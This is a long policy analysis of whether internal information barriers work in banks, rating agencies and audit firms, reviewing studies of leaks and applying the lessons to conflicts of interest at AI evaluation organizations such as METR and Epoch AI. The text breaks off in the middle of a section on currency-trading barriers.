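# Do Internal Information Barriers Work? Evidence from Banks, Rating Agencies and Audit Firms, and What It Means for AI Evaluators

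## What an information barrier is and what it is meant to stop

Many organizations judge a company and also earn money from it. An investment bank publishes research on whether investors should buy a company's shares, and may also be collecting a fee from that company for selling new ones. An audit firm signs off a company's accounts and may also sell it tax advice. Organizations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour have a similar conflict, since they depend on the developer for access to the model and sometimes for money. Such organizations commonly say that an internal barrier protects their judgement from these interests. How well it does so depends on what the barrier stops, and barriers in finance were first introduced to prevent a different problem, insider trading.

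An information barrier consists of rules, access controls and physical separation that stop confidential information passing between parts of one organization. Older texts call it a "Chinese wall". Poser (1988) pointed out in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* that the wall is mostly a metaphor for internal rules, sometimes with procedures for checking that staff follow them. In this report, the assessor is the person or body that judges a company, and the commercial side is everyone in or around the assessor's organization who gains when that company is pleased.

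### The usual parts

In June 1991 NASD (1991), an association that then supervised US brokers, set out the minimum elements of a barrier in a joint memorandum with the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC (2012), the US securities regulator, later found that brokers often also monitored key cards and computer access. Together the two documents give roughly this inventory:

| Part | How it works | Record it leaves |
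|---|---|---|
| Separate offices and systems | Traders and sales staff sit apart from departments that regularly receive secrets; those departments keep their own files | Key-card and network access rights |
| Need-to-know access | Only staff who need the information for their work see it | Logs of who opened which files |
| Watch list | Compliance staff scrutinise trading in a company's securities, usually without stopping it or telling the rest of the firm | Dates of listing and removal, and a contact who can explain them |
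| Restricted list | The firm tells its staff which securities they may not recommend or trade | The same, with the time of day |
| Supervised conversations | An employee who has to learn a secret "crosses the wall" and counts as a temporary member of the banking department | Employee, department, date, company concerned, and who asked |
| Compliance office | It supervises contacts between departments, reviews trades and investigates odd ones | Signed reviews, and a file on each investigation |

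NASD did not require a firm to write down its reasons for putting a company on a list, as long as the named contact could explain them if a regulator asked. If the firm kept no written record, an outsider checking the barrier years later has to rely on someone's memory.

The compliance office, often called the "control room", also depends on the people it polices. *Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012), a lawyer's account of the SEC's examination of nineteen brokers, describes how the office learned of a deal from the bankers working on it, who could be slow to report it. Some brokers also classed senior executives as "above the wall", which meant they received secrets while managing units that traded, and nobody monitored or restricted them.

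### Where it came from

Banks once treated sharing confidential information between departments as a selling point. *The Commercial Bank Trust Department and the "Wall"* (Herman and Safanda, 1972), which drew on interviews with about 300 people at 65 banks, describes how a bank's lending officers traditionally passed what they knew about borrowers to its trust department, which invested money for clients. Courts expected a careful trustee to use such knowledge. From 1961, however, the SEC and the federal courts began to treat trading on inside information in the public markets as fraud, so using that knowledge became a legal risk.

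The first formal barrier in US securities law came after a leak at the broker Merrill Lynch. In June 1966 Merrill was managing an offering of convertible bonds for the planemaker Douglas Aircraft, worth $75 million according to Time. Douglas told Merrill's underwriting department that it had sharply cut its earnings forecasts. The underwriters told the institutional sales desk, which told several large customers, who sold their shares and bet that the price would fall. Merrill kept buying Douglas stock for other customers who didn't know about the cut. In November 1968 Merrill settled with the SEC, without admitting the allegations, and promised to keep such information inside the underwriting division.

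The promise had exceptions. The original policy, which Poser reproduces, let the information reach senior executives, the legal department and any research staff whose views the underwriters wanted. The SEC declined to endorse the policy, saying it could not determine in advance that it would be adequate.

A barrier that works can leave a firm's salesmen recommending shares that their colleagues have bad news about. The broker Shearson, Hammill had bad news about a shipping client, Tidal Marine, while its salesmen were still recommending the shares. A customer sued. Shearson argued that its barrier had kept the news from the salesmen, but in 1974 a federal district court rejected that defence. The SEC suggested using a restricted list, which means the firm stops making any recommendation about a client's shares when it takes the client on. Because the firm stops before it receives any secret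 information, stopping doesn't reveal any.

The lawyer Leonard Chazen argued that small investors lose useful advice while a security is on the restricted list, and that only information of overwhelming importance should put it there. Lipton and Mazur (1976), in *The Chinese Wall*, replied that nobody had evidence of this benefit to small investors, and that if the list were reserved for momentous news, adding a security would reveal that such news existed. Their second point seems hard to refute. The restricted list is in effect a firm-wide version of recusal, in which a person withdraws from a judgement because they have an interest in it.

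Congress turned the practice into a duty in 1988. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires every registered broker to "establish, maintain, and enforce written policies and procedures reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of material non-public information. Information is "material", roughly, if it is likely to matter to an investor or to the share price. The section does not mention whether the firm's research is honest. The audit office of the US Congress found that no clearly defined standards for judging compliance existed until late June 1991 (GAO, 1991).

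British rules go further and give a firm legal protection for having a barrier. Under *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, part of the UK financial regulator's FCA Handbook, a firm that withholds information behind a barrier has a defence if someone later complains that it should have disclosed or used that information. The firm must take reasonable steps to keep the barrier effective and adequately monitored. Poser thought the evidence that barriers work was too thin to support a legal defence, and suspected that some firms used the wall as a convenient fiction to avoid liability. A quarter of a century later, Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls*, used more data to make much the same complaint, that barriers fail in important contexts but keep their legal effect. A firm can therefore have good reason to maintain a barrier on paper whether or not it stops information from spreading.

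### The same conflict in five settings

In an investment bank, the research analyst rates a company's shares while colleagues compete to handle the company's next share sale or merger. A "sell" rating may lose the bank that business, so colleagues may press the analyst for a better one. The bank also holds the company's confidential information, which could leak. People often treat the pressure and the leaks as one problem, probably because the same bank faces both.

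A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Usually the borrower chooses and pays the agency, which is called issuer-pays or, more generally, assessed party pays. The agency may see confidential figures, and it should. The problem is that a borrower who expects a poor grade can take its fee to a competitor.

Companies pay audit firms to check their accounts on behalf of shareholders. Many audit firms also sell consulting, tax and other non-audit services. If a client buys both, an auditor who refuses to sign off on its accounts risks losing those fees as well as the audit fee. Stopping consultants from sharing information with auditors would not help much here, because a consultant who knows the client's systems could improve the audit. UK regulators have instead pushed the largest firms to ring-fence their audit practices, which means giving them separate leadership,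 accounts and pay under the same owner.

An evaluation organization is a body outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. To test a model before release, it needs the developer's permission and often technical help that only the developer's engineers can give. A developer that receives a harsh report may not invite the evaluator back. Evaluators also hold valuable confidential information. They know what an unreleased model can do, and they have the test questions, which lose their value if the developer trains on them.

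A lab safety team tests its own employer's models or advises on whether they are safe to release, and that employer has a commercial interest in the answer. An information barrier around such a team would mostly do harm, because people who judge whether a model is safe need to see nearly everything about it. They also need to be able to tell the colleagues launching it to wait.

### Leaks and pressure

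Some barriers stop information from leaving the people entitled to it, while others stop pressure from reaching the people who make judgments. Poser's list of sixteen conflicts in a financial conglomerate includes both problems without separating them. Four conflicts concern staff who trade on non-public information or pass it on, as when a banker tells the trading desk about a coming merger. Five concern one department pressuring another, as when a commercial bank tries to talk the advisory department out of a negative opinion. Most of the rest are ways of favouring the firm over a customer, or one customer over another.

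Restricting who sees confidential information addresses its misuse but does little about commercial pressure on judgements. An analyst can learn from the newspapers that the bank wants a company's business. Structural separation might help with this pressure. It means a lasting arrangement of ownership, payment, reporting lines or permitted business that keeps commercial interests away from a judgement. The 2003 settlement between US regulators and large investment banks moved in that direction by changing how analysts were paid and supervised. The two remedies overlap a little, because a firm can also use an information barrier against pressure by hiding commercial facts from its assessors, such as how much each client pays. This works only while the assessors cannot guess those facts.

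Pressure travels by five main routes.

The commercial side can influence assessors through pay and promotion. It may set an assessor's bonus or have a say in it, or the assessor's boss may answer to someone who sells. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020) describes a case that shows how pay can defeat a rule about information. Deutsche Bank's US securities arm forbade analysts to share research in progress with customers, but based their pay partly on customers' assessments of them. Some analysts privately told customers to "get out" of shares that their published research rated "hold". The SEC also faulted the firm's loose definitions and weak monitoring, and the firm paid a $9 million penalty in 2016. The pressure came from investors rather than the companies being assessed, but pressure from those companies would have worked the same way.

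**Revenue.** Even an assessor on a fixed salary knows that the unit will shrink if its largest client leaves. This route is harder to close than the first because losing a client affects the whole organization's budget, and the managers who feel that pressure most also decide how many assessors to employ.

The assessed company controls access that the assessor needs, such as meetings with management, documents or an unreleased model. The company loses little by withholding that access, and doing so leaves no payment record for an auditor to find. For evaluation organizations, access may matter more than money.

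An **ownership** conflict arises when the assessor, or its parent, holds a stake in the company it judges. In Poser's example, a trading desk owns a block of shares and wants the brokers to recommend them. Staff of an AI developer who hold its shares are in a similar position when they advise on a release.

An assessor who hopes to be hired by the company they are assessing has a reason to go easy on it, and checking current payments won't reveal that conflict of interest.

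A senior executive "above the wall" can also leak information across it or put pressure on staff. Monitoring might catch the leaks, but a log of opened files won't show the pressure from an executive who may control budgets and careers on both sides.

### Inferring what nobody records

Leaks are rarely documented. The SEC's examiners found a significant amount of informal, undocumented contact between groups that held confidential information and groups that could profit from it. Compliance reviews can also go unrecorded. According to Barrack and colleagues, compliance staff at the brokerage Wells Fargo Advisors reviewed purchases of Burger King shares that a broker had made shortly before a takeover, missed several warning signs and closed the matter. The firm kept no records of reviews that ended in "no findings", so it could not show that it had been checking.

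Researchers therefore work backwards from trades. Tuch's *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers* (2014) proposed that regulators do the same, using statistics to rule out superior skill and coincidence. Mergers are a natural place to look because the bank advising on the deal knows about it beforehand, and the target's share price rises by 20% on average on the day of the announcement, according to Newswise's *Protecting confidential information within a bank may not be compatible with profit*. Any mutual funds that bank runs are "affiliated", meaning that they belong to the same corporate group or have a business tie to the company concerned. The finance professor Tim Mooney compared trading around 3,846 mergers on this basis. Other researchers look at unscheduled news. *Conflicts of Interest in Banks*, by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, found that banks traded in the right direction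 before such news came out.

The standard tool for such comparisons is difference-in-differences, which sets the change in an exposed group against the change in a similar unexposed group over the same period. Suppose an affiliated fund's trading in a company rises from 100 to 130 on the day of an event. That looks suspicious until one checks an unrelated fund, whose trading rose from 100 to 120 on the same day. Whatever moved the unrelated fund (public rumours, a busy market) presumably moved the affiliated one as well, so the calculation takes it away:

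(130 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 10

Subtracting the unrelated fund's change of 20 from the affiliated fund's change of 30 leaves 10 to explain. That difference does not by itself show a leak, because the subtraction assumes that both funds would have changed by the same amount without inside information, and this may be false. If the affiliated fund always rises by 30 on busy days when the other rises by 20, the 10 is just its normal pattern. Researchers check for this by looking at earlier days when there was no secret to leak. They also need many events, because one fund's change on one day could have many causes. If the unrelated fund also had a tip, the subtraction will understate the problem.

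The same calculation can detect pressure if it uses judgements instead of trades. A researcher can measure how a bank's analysts change their ratings of a company after the bank wins its business, and compare that with the change in ratings of the same company by analysts at banks that won none. The winning bank's analysts may still have a legitimate reason for their optimism, since the bank might have won the business because they already liked the company.

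## Finding where commercial pressure reaches an AI evaluator

Comparisons of that kind need many past judgements, and most organizations that evaluate AI models have published too few. So anyone designing an internal separation for such an organization has to look for the pressure in advance. They can start by listing, for each company the organization assesses, what that company could give or withhold and which decisions this could bias. The decisions to check are which tests to run, how much effort to put into them, how to word the findings, when to release them, and whether to publish them at all.

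Effort is probably the hardest of these to check from outside. Suppose an evaluator spends a week trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and fails. It might succeed with another month and better tools. If it stops after the week, its report will be reassuring and contain no errors for a reader to find.

Developers currently have some influence over most of these decisions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how developers of the most capable ("frontier") models grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developers can then substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that these companies largely control who conducts a test, who pays for it and how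 people interpret the results. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluation organizations, so they know these contracts first-hand and would also benefit from better ones.

### A checklist

| Route | What the company can give or withhold | Decisions most exposed | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Fees, grants, free computing, the next contract | Effort, wording | What share of income comes from this company, counting free model use at list price? What work would stop without it? |
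| Model access | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, engineers' help | Choice of tests, timing | Can the company end access whenever it likes? Who runs the model during the test? |
| Ownership | A stake in the evaluator, an offer to buy it, ownership of its test questions | Choice of tests, publication | Who owns the evaluator, the questions and the answers? Does the evaluator hold shares in the company? |
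| Publication rights | Approval of the text, redactions, permission to name the company | Wording, timing, publication | What can the company delete, delay or veto, and would readers know? |
| Staff | Job offers, shares, personal ties | Effort, wording | Who on the team has a stake in the company or is discussing a job there? |

To fill in the table, the designer can imagine that the evaluator is about to publish the most damaging honest report it could write about the company, then list everything the company could do over the following year without breaking a contract. If the company could deny the evaluator access to its next model, that belongs in the table even if the company has never threatened to do so.

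*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. It counted a resource as the evaluator's own only if the provider could not withdraw it at will. A philanthropic grant qualified for the period it covered, while free credits from a provider counted only in part. Projects that designed their own tests without controlling the computing, data, funding or model access never reached more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without risking one's access. It is still a reason for a designer to ask about the computing as well as the test design.

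The same researchers looked at who did what in three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for one test, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the report, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. A named role in an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator could have repeated it alone.

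The staff row matters even where nobody has changed jobs. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes of the evaluation organization METR wrote that METR competes directly with AI companies for researchers. An evaluator's best people write their reports knowing that they can usually earn more at a company they assess.

### Who pays for the tests in system cards

A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model. It typically lists the tests that the developer and outsiders ran. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organization behind it, and then to that organization's funders. It found 519 evaluations, about seven per card.

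Of these, 68% were internal to the developer. The other 166 or so, a little over two per card, were external, and the same outside evaluators recur across developers. Some developers fund outside evaluators that help evaluate them. Outside evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than it would be under random allocation.

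The 68% figure is a less reliable guide to how much scrutiny comes from outsiders than it may seem, because it counts a multiple-choice quiz that runs overnight the same as a month of experts trying to break a model's safeguards. Outsiders may therefore provide more than a third of the serious testing, or much less.

The mapping also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so its count of developer-funded evaluators is a minimum. Even Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that is fairly open about its funding, lists only donations of $70,000 or more in *Funders* and says it may omit client engagements worth less than $30,000. Free computing may never appear as income. A developer can also leave an unwelcome test out of its system card, in which case the mapping has no record of the test to include.

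When developers do most of the testing, they also choose most of what gets tested. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 reports that developers released with 248 outside sources, on subjects such as bias, privacy and labour, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Outside evaluators, however independent, cannot supply facts that only developers know. Interviews with developers suggested that disclosing some of these facts, such as where the training data came from, gets low priority unless it helps to sell the product or a rule requires it.

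### METR's pilot with four developers

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most capable AI agents. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Its 2026 pilot is useful to people designing information barriers because cash payments can't explain any pressure that remained.

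METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is more than 300 pages long.

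The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR had previously accepted arrangements that required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to ask permission. In response, it made minor edits to correct details or add information.

A company could withdraw for any reason, without METR telling the public, until it had approved the use of any of its non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself and then left. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

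Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction explicitly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. At the top of the report, METR states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. This statement is useful, but it depends on the same judgement, which a wish to keep the companies happy could bias. A more lenient evaluator would flag fewer redactions, and its report would look more complete.

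METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. The results included the silent exit and a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, which many careful authors would do anyway. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

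Of the decisions on the checklist, the companies' control of access influenced those about wording and publication. METR does not report that this control affected its choice of tests or its effort. This is somewhat reassuring, but an evaluator can report only the influences it has noticed.

Avoiding comparisons may have been a reasonable concession for access. Buck, of the AI safety organization Redwood, argues in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that easy comparisons put pressure on companies to behave better but also give them more to lose by sharing secrets with an assessor. Buck says that Redwood depends less on official relationships with developers and that losing those relationships would not threaten its existence. An evaluator in that position can be blunter but may see fewer secrets.

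An evaluator could also respond to withheld access by giving a company a bad score for whatever it won't show. According to Buck, the website AI Lab Watch rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. The penalty gives companies a reason to disclose more, but people with inside knowledge can dismiss the score as wrong.

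An information barrier would not have removed METR's conflict of interest. METR already has a strict barrier. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's secrets, but METR's leaders still know that they will want access to the next model.

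The contract could also let the evaluator name the participants on the first day, so that no company could leave unnoticed. It could let the evaluator publish how many redactions each company requested and how many the evaluator contested. Some companies might refuse to take part on those terms, which is presumably why METR offered easier ones in a pilot. Someone who does not manage the relationship with a company could decide which of its redactions to contest, though in a small organization that person would still know what the evaluator could lose by contesting them.

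### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, of very hard original mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without naming the company that had paid for it. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing.

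The agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Epoch then named OpenAI as its partner, but did not explain until January who owned the problems or who could see the answers. Anyone mapping the funders of AI tests in November 2024 would have missed OpenAI.

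Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. Epoch said in its clarification that it could have told them an AI company was sponsoring the work. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was allowed to mention an AI company but not to name it. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

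A developer with such access can train a model on the answers. It can also test several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that scores best. There was no public evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, and it had verbally agreed with Epoch not to. But when OpenAI announced a record score for o3, nobody outside the company could check the score on problems whose answers OpenAI did not have. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. Glazer said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on held-out problems, which it was still developing.

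OpenAI would receive the questions for those 50 problems but not the solutions. This information barrier suits the problem, because it is a warning sign if a model does much worse on the held-out problems than on equally difficult ones whose answers the developer has. The barrier is only partial, since a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

No such barrier could have removed the rest of the conflict. OpenAI would still have owned the held-out problems, and Epoch would still have needed OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned questions and answers with anyone else. A contract clause caused the late disclosure. Epoch did keep the important right to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.

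Keeping questions secret also has drawbacks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and thirteen benchmarks. When the simulated evaluator withheld its questions and how it weighted different skills, scores moved closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further away on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast. Secrecy may also let mistakes survive, because fewer people can check the questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and Epoch now states this on the benchmark's page.

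Epoch AI set up a later benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, differently, with support from a Schmidt Sciences grant. Its pilot set had 14 problems that, as far as Epoch knew, nobody had solved, so Epoch had no answers to leak at the release. Computer programs check proposed solutions. Epoch charges for access to these programs, but promises to grant access uniformly and to give no customer exclusivity. Buyers must tell Epoch if they solve a problem. This design removes most of the information problem, but some of the commercial problem remains because OpenAI appears among Epoch's 2026 clients for the checking program.

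### When a developer buys into the firm

Scale AI mainly supplies AI developers with labelled training data rather than assessing them, but like an evaluation organization, it held confidential information from several competitors at once. In June 2025 one of those competitors, Meta, bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion (Fortune, 2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to work on "superintelligence", planned to take some employees with him, and kept a seat on Scale's board.

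Meta's influence over Scale AI had formal limits. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) described the stake as a non-voting minority holding. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said the company would operate independently and keep its customers' data secure, according to the technology site BitDegree. OODA Loop's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* described the worry that Meta might learn more about its rivals' AI development.

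Reuters soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. According to Verdict, which drew on the Reuters report, Google spent $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had set aside $200 million for 2025. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were reportedly pulling back as well.

OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence because it began before Meta invested, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Winds Down Involvement With Scale AI* put the start six to twelve months earlier. OpenAI's finance chief first said that the company would keep working with Scale, but days later a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing the work out.

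An information barrier should have suited this conflict better than the others described here, because customers feared a leak. A good barrier might well have prevented one, and none of these reports describes an actual leak. But customers could not inspect the barrier, and Wang now had both a job at Meta and a seat on Scale's board, much like the bank executives who sat "above the wall". Former Scale employees would also take what they remembered to Meta. A customer that can move its work to another supplier has little reason to wait for proof that the promises will hold.

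An evaluation organization could lose access to models as well as revenue in the same way. If one developer bought a large stake in it, the others might stop giving it unreleased models, regardless of what its access logs showed. It would then depend more on its new part-owner. The designer can plan for this by agreeing in advance that the evaluator will notify every assessed company of a proposed stake, and will return or destroy a company's confidential material on request.

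Evaluators can also own shares in AI companies. Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. A small holding of this kind creates a much weaker incentive than Meta's 49% stake, but it is still a source of commercial pressure.

A developer can also buy a testing firm outright. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. Promptfoo's software helps companies find security weaknesses in the AI systems they build, and OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted its tools. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating AI agents, and to continue the free open-source version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. Promptfoo was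 small, with a reported valuation of $86 million after a July 2025 funding round, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*.

Promptfoo's software also tests models from Anthropic, Google and other competitors of its new owner. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, by the investment research firm Sacra, suggests that companies using several developers' models may now prefer a neutral supplier, but it does not show that any customers have left Promptfoo.

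An information barrier could usefully keep the weaknesses that Promptfoo finds in a rival's model from OpenAI's own model teams. It would not limit OpenAI's power as owner to decide which attacks the software tries, which developers' models get the most engineering time, and how prominently a report displays a failure. Once the purchase closes, OpenAI will also control the pay and careers of the people making those choices. Outsiders can partly check the software by reading the open-source version's code and running its tests on OpenAI's models themselves, but they would have more trouble noticing a test that Promptfoo's staff never wrote.

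## Restricting who sees confidential information

Scale AI's customers left without waiting to learn whether its information barrier would work. Research on banks gives a rough idea of what they could have expected. Several research teams found signs in trades or forecasts that information from a bank's lenders had reached its traders, funds or analysts. One team found hardly any sign of this, and another found that the barriers between banks' currency dealers and their funds seem to work.

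### Loans and the trades that followed

A company that wants a bank loan has to tell the bank how its business is doing, and usually has to keep reporting until it repays the loan. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, examined what mutual funds did after a bank in the same group made a loan. The funds raised their stakes in the borrower by far more than unaffiliated funds did. They also tended to buy borrowers' shares that went on to do unusually well and sell ones that went on to do badly, which suggests they knew something other investors didn't.

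The pattern appeared mostly in funds near the lending bank and in young, small and poorly performing fund families. Massa and Rehman concluded that the information travelled informally, for example between people who knew each other. If so, restricting access to files would have done little to stop it, and locating the funds farther from the bank might have done more.

These funds chose shares well, which makes it less likely that they were buying to support the share price of a borrower their bank valued. Funds that bought for that reason, under commercial pressure rather than because of a leak, would probably do badly on the shares. *Asset Management within Commercial Banking Groups* also found no relation, among US-based funds, between their performance and measures of conflict with the parent bank's lending division.

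Research analysts can also use leaked information. Martin and Chen (2011), in *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?*, compared analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings before and after the analyst's bank lent it money. They measured the change against the same analyst's forecasts for companies that hadn't borrowed from the bank, and against forecasts for the same borrower by analysts who didn't work for a bank. Relative to these, the bank analyst's error fell after the loan by about 17% of the average error. The improvement appeared only when the bank had led the group of lenders, and it was concentrated among borrowers with bad news. The lead bank normally deals most closely with the borrower, so this pattern fits a leak better than general skill.

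Funds and other institutions that join a shared ("syndicated") loan also see private information. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) cites a finding by Ivashina and Sun (2011) that these institutions earned unusually good returns around major changes to a loan's terms, when lenders are likely to have new information about the borrower.

### German banks, 2012 to 2017

Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber's study, revised in July 2026, is probably the strongest evidence that leaks continued after the 2008 financial crisis. They linked the German financial regulator's data on every trade by a bank with a German licence to the central bank's register of large loans, which supervisors had never done. Their analysis covered about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, made around the time of 39,994 pieces of corporate news. They counted a bank as a company's main lender if it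 was the company's largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans.

Skill could also explain this pattern, since a bank that lends to carmakers may simply understand carmakers. The researchers therefore concentrated on unscheduled news, such as profit warnings, which even an expert would find hard to predict. To profit from such news, a bank has to trade in the right direction beforehand and reverse the trade afterwards. Chance alone would give a bank both right in 25% of cases. Across all events the banks managed 25.7%, so overall they showed almost no skill. When a bank was the company's main lender and the unscheduled news moved the share price by more than 2%, the probability of getting both right rose by 6.2 percentage points. Banks began building these positions up to four weeks before the news.

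A bank earned roughly €400,000 more a quarter from trading a borrower's shares than from trading other companies' shares. The estimate doubled when the researchers compared the same bank's trading in the same company when the bank had a lending relationship with it and when it did not. The average lender had 11 such relationships, so even the lower estimate comes to about €4.4 million a quarter per lender.

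Banks also traded unusually well in a company's shares only while they were lending to it, not before or after. Another test looked at news involving both a borrower and a company the bank did not lend to, such as a joint venture between them. The bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the non-borrower's shares in the right direction before this joint news, but not before the non-borrower's other news. That pattern is hard to explain by expertise.

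Haselmann and colleagues could not observe how the information travelled. Someone may have told the traders directly, or the information may have reached them through the bank's risk managers, who sit "above the wall" because German and EU rules require one central unit to oversee the whole bank's exposure. Suppose the trading desk has bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and the bank's lending staff learn that good news is coming. A risk manager who sees both can lower the desk's trading limit without giving a reason, and the traders can guess why. Banks were more likely to close positions that upcoming news would have hurt. This supports the risk-manager explanation but doesn't prove it, because a direct tip would produce the same pattern.

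Some of the trading looks deliberate. Banks built their profitable positions from many small trades rather than a few large ones, and they switched to this style in a company's shares when they began lending to it. The effect also vanished for news that moved the price by more than 10%, though lenders would presumably hear about such news too. Almost all the insider trading prosecutions that the German regulator disclosed for those years involved price moves above 10%. Outsiders also seem to have noticed something, because in private trades, where the other side knows which bank it is dealing with, banks got worse prices on their borrowers' shares than on other shares.

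### A study that found little

Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, looked for the same kind of leak in the US and found little evidence of it. They used trading records from individual brokers for 1997 to 2002 to test whether an investment bank's clients traded on what the bank had learned by advising on takeovers, selling new shares or lending.

The studies probably disagree partly because they looked at different traders. Griffin and his co-authors studied mainly trades by banks' clients, while the German study looked at banks' trades for their own accounts. A bank keeps the whole profit when it trades on confidential information itself, but can only hope for future commissions when it tips off a client.

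The data differ too. Much of the earlier evidence of leaks came from US institutions' quarterly reports of their holdings. If a fund owned no shares in a company at the end of March and many at the end of June, those reports don't show whether it bought before or after a takeover bid in May. Griffin and colleagues argued that their more detailed records cast doubt on such findings. This is a fair objection to studies based on quarterly reports, but it does not apply to the German study, which had data on every trade.

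*Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* also suggests that institutions are reluctant to use inside information in ways that others could trace. An investor who got a tip from a takeover adviser and then bought the shares through the same adviser's brokers would leave an obvious trail. The small trades in Germany fit this explanation, because people who want to avoid notice will leave less evidence where regulators and researchers look first. If this explanation is right, finding no sign of leaks in one set of records is weak evidence that a barrier works.

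### Testing the barrier in currency trading

Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, tested barriers in a market where they could see nearly everything. The Bank of Israel collects almost every trade in the shekel, with the names of both sides. The data covered about 20 million trades from January 2019 to March 2024, by 7,775 funds and by dealers from 46 groups. (A dealer is a firm that buys and sells currency for clients.)

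Many banking groups own a dealer and several funds. They keep a barrier between the dealer and the funds, but not between one fund and another. Dealers and funds under the same owner also almost completely avoided trading with each other. In more than five years they made four trades, worth a total of $5.51.

The test uses unusually large trades because a firm that makes one probably has valuable information. An "event" is a day on which a firm makes a trade among the largest 0.1% of its own trades. If a dealer makes such a trade and someone shares the information that prompted it with a fund in the same group, the fund should trade more that day or soon afterwards.

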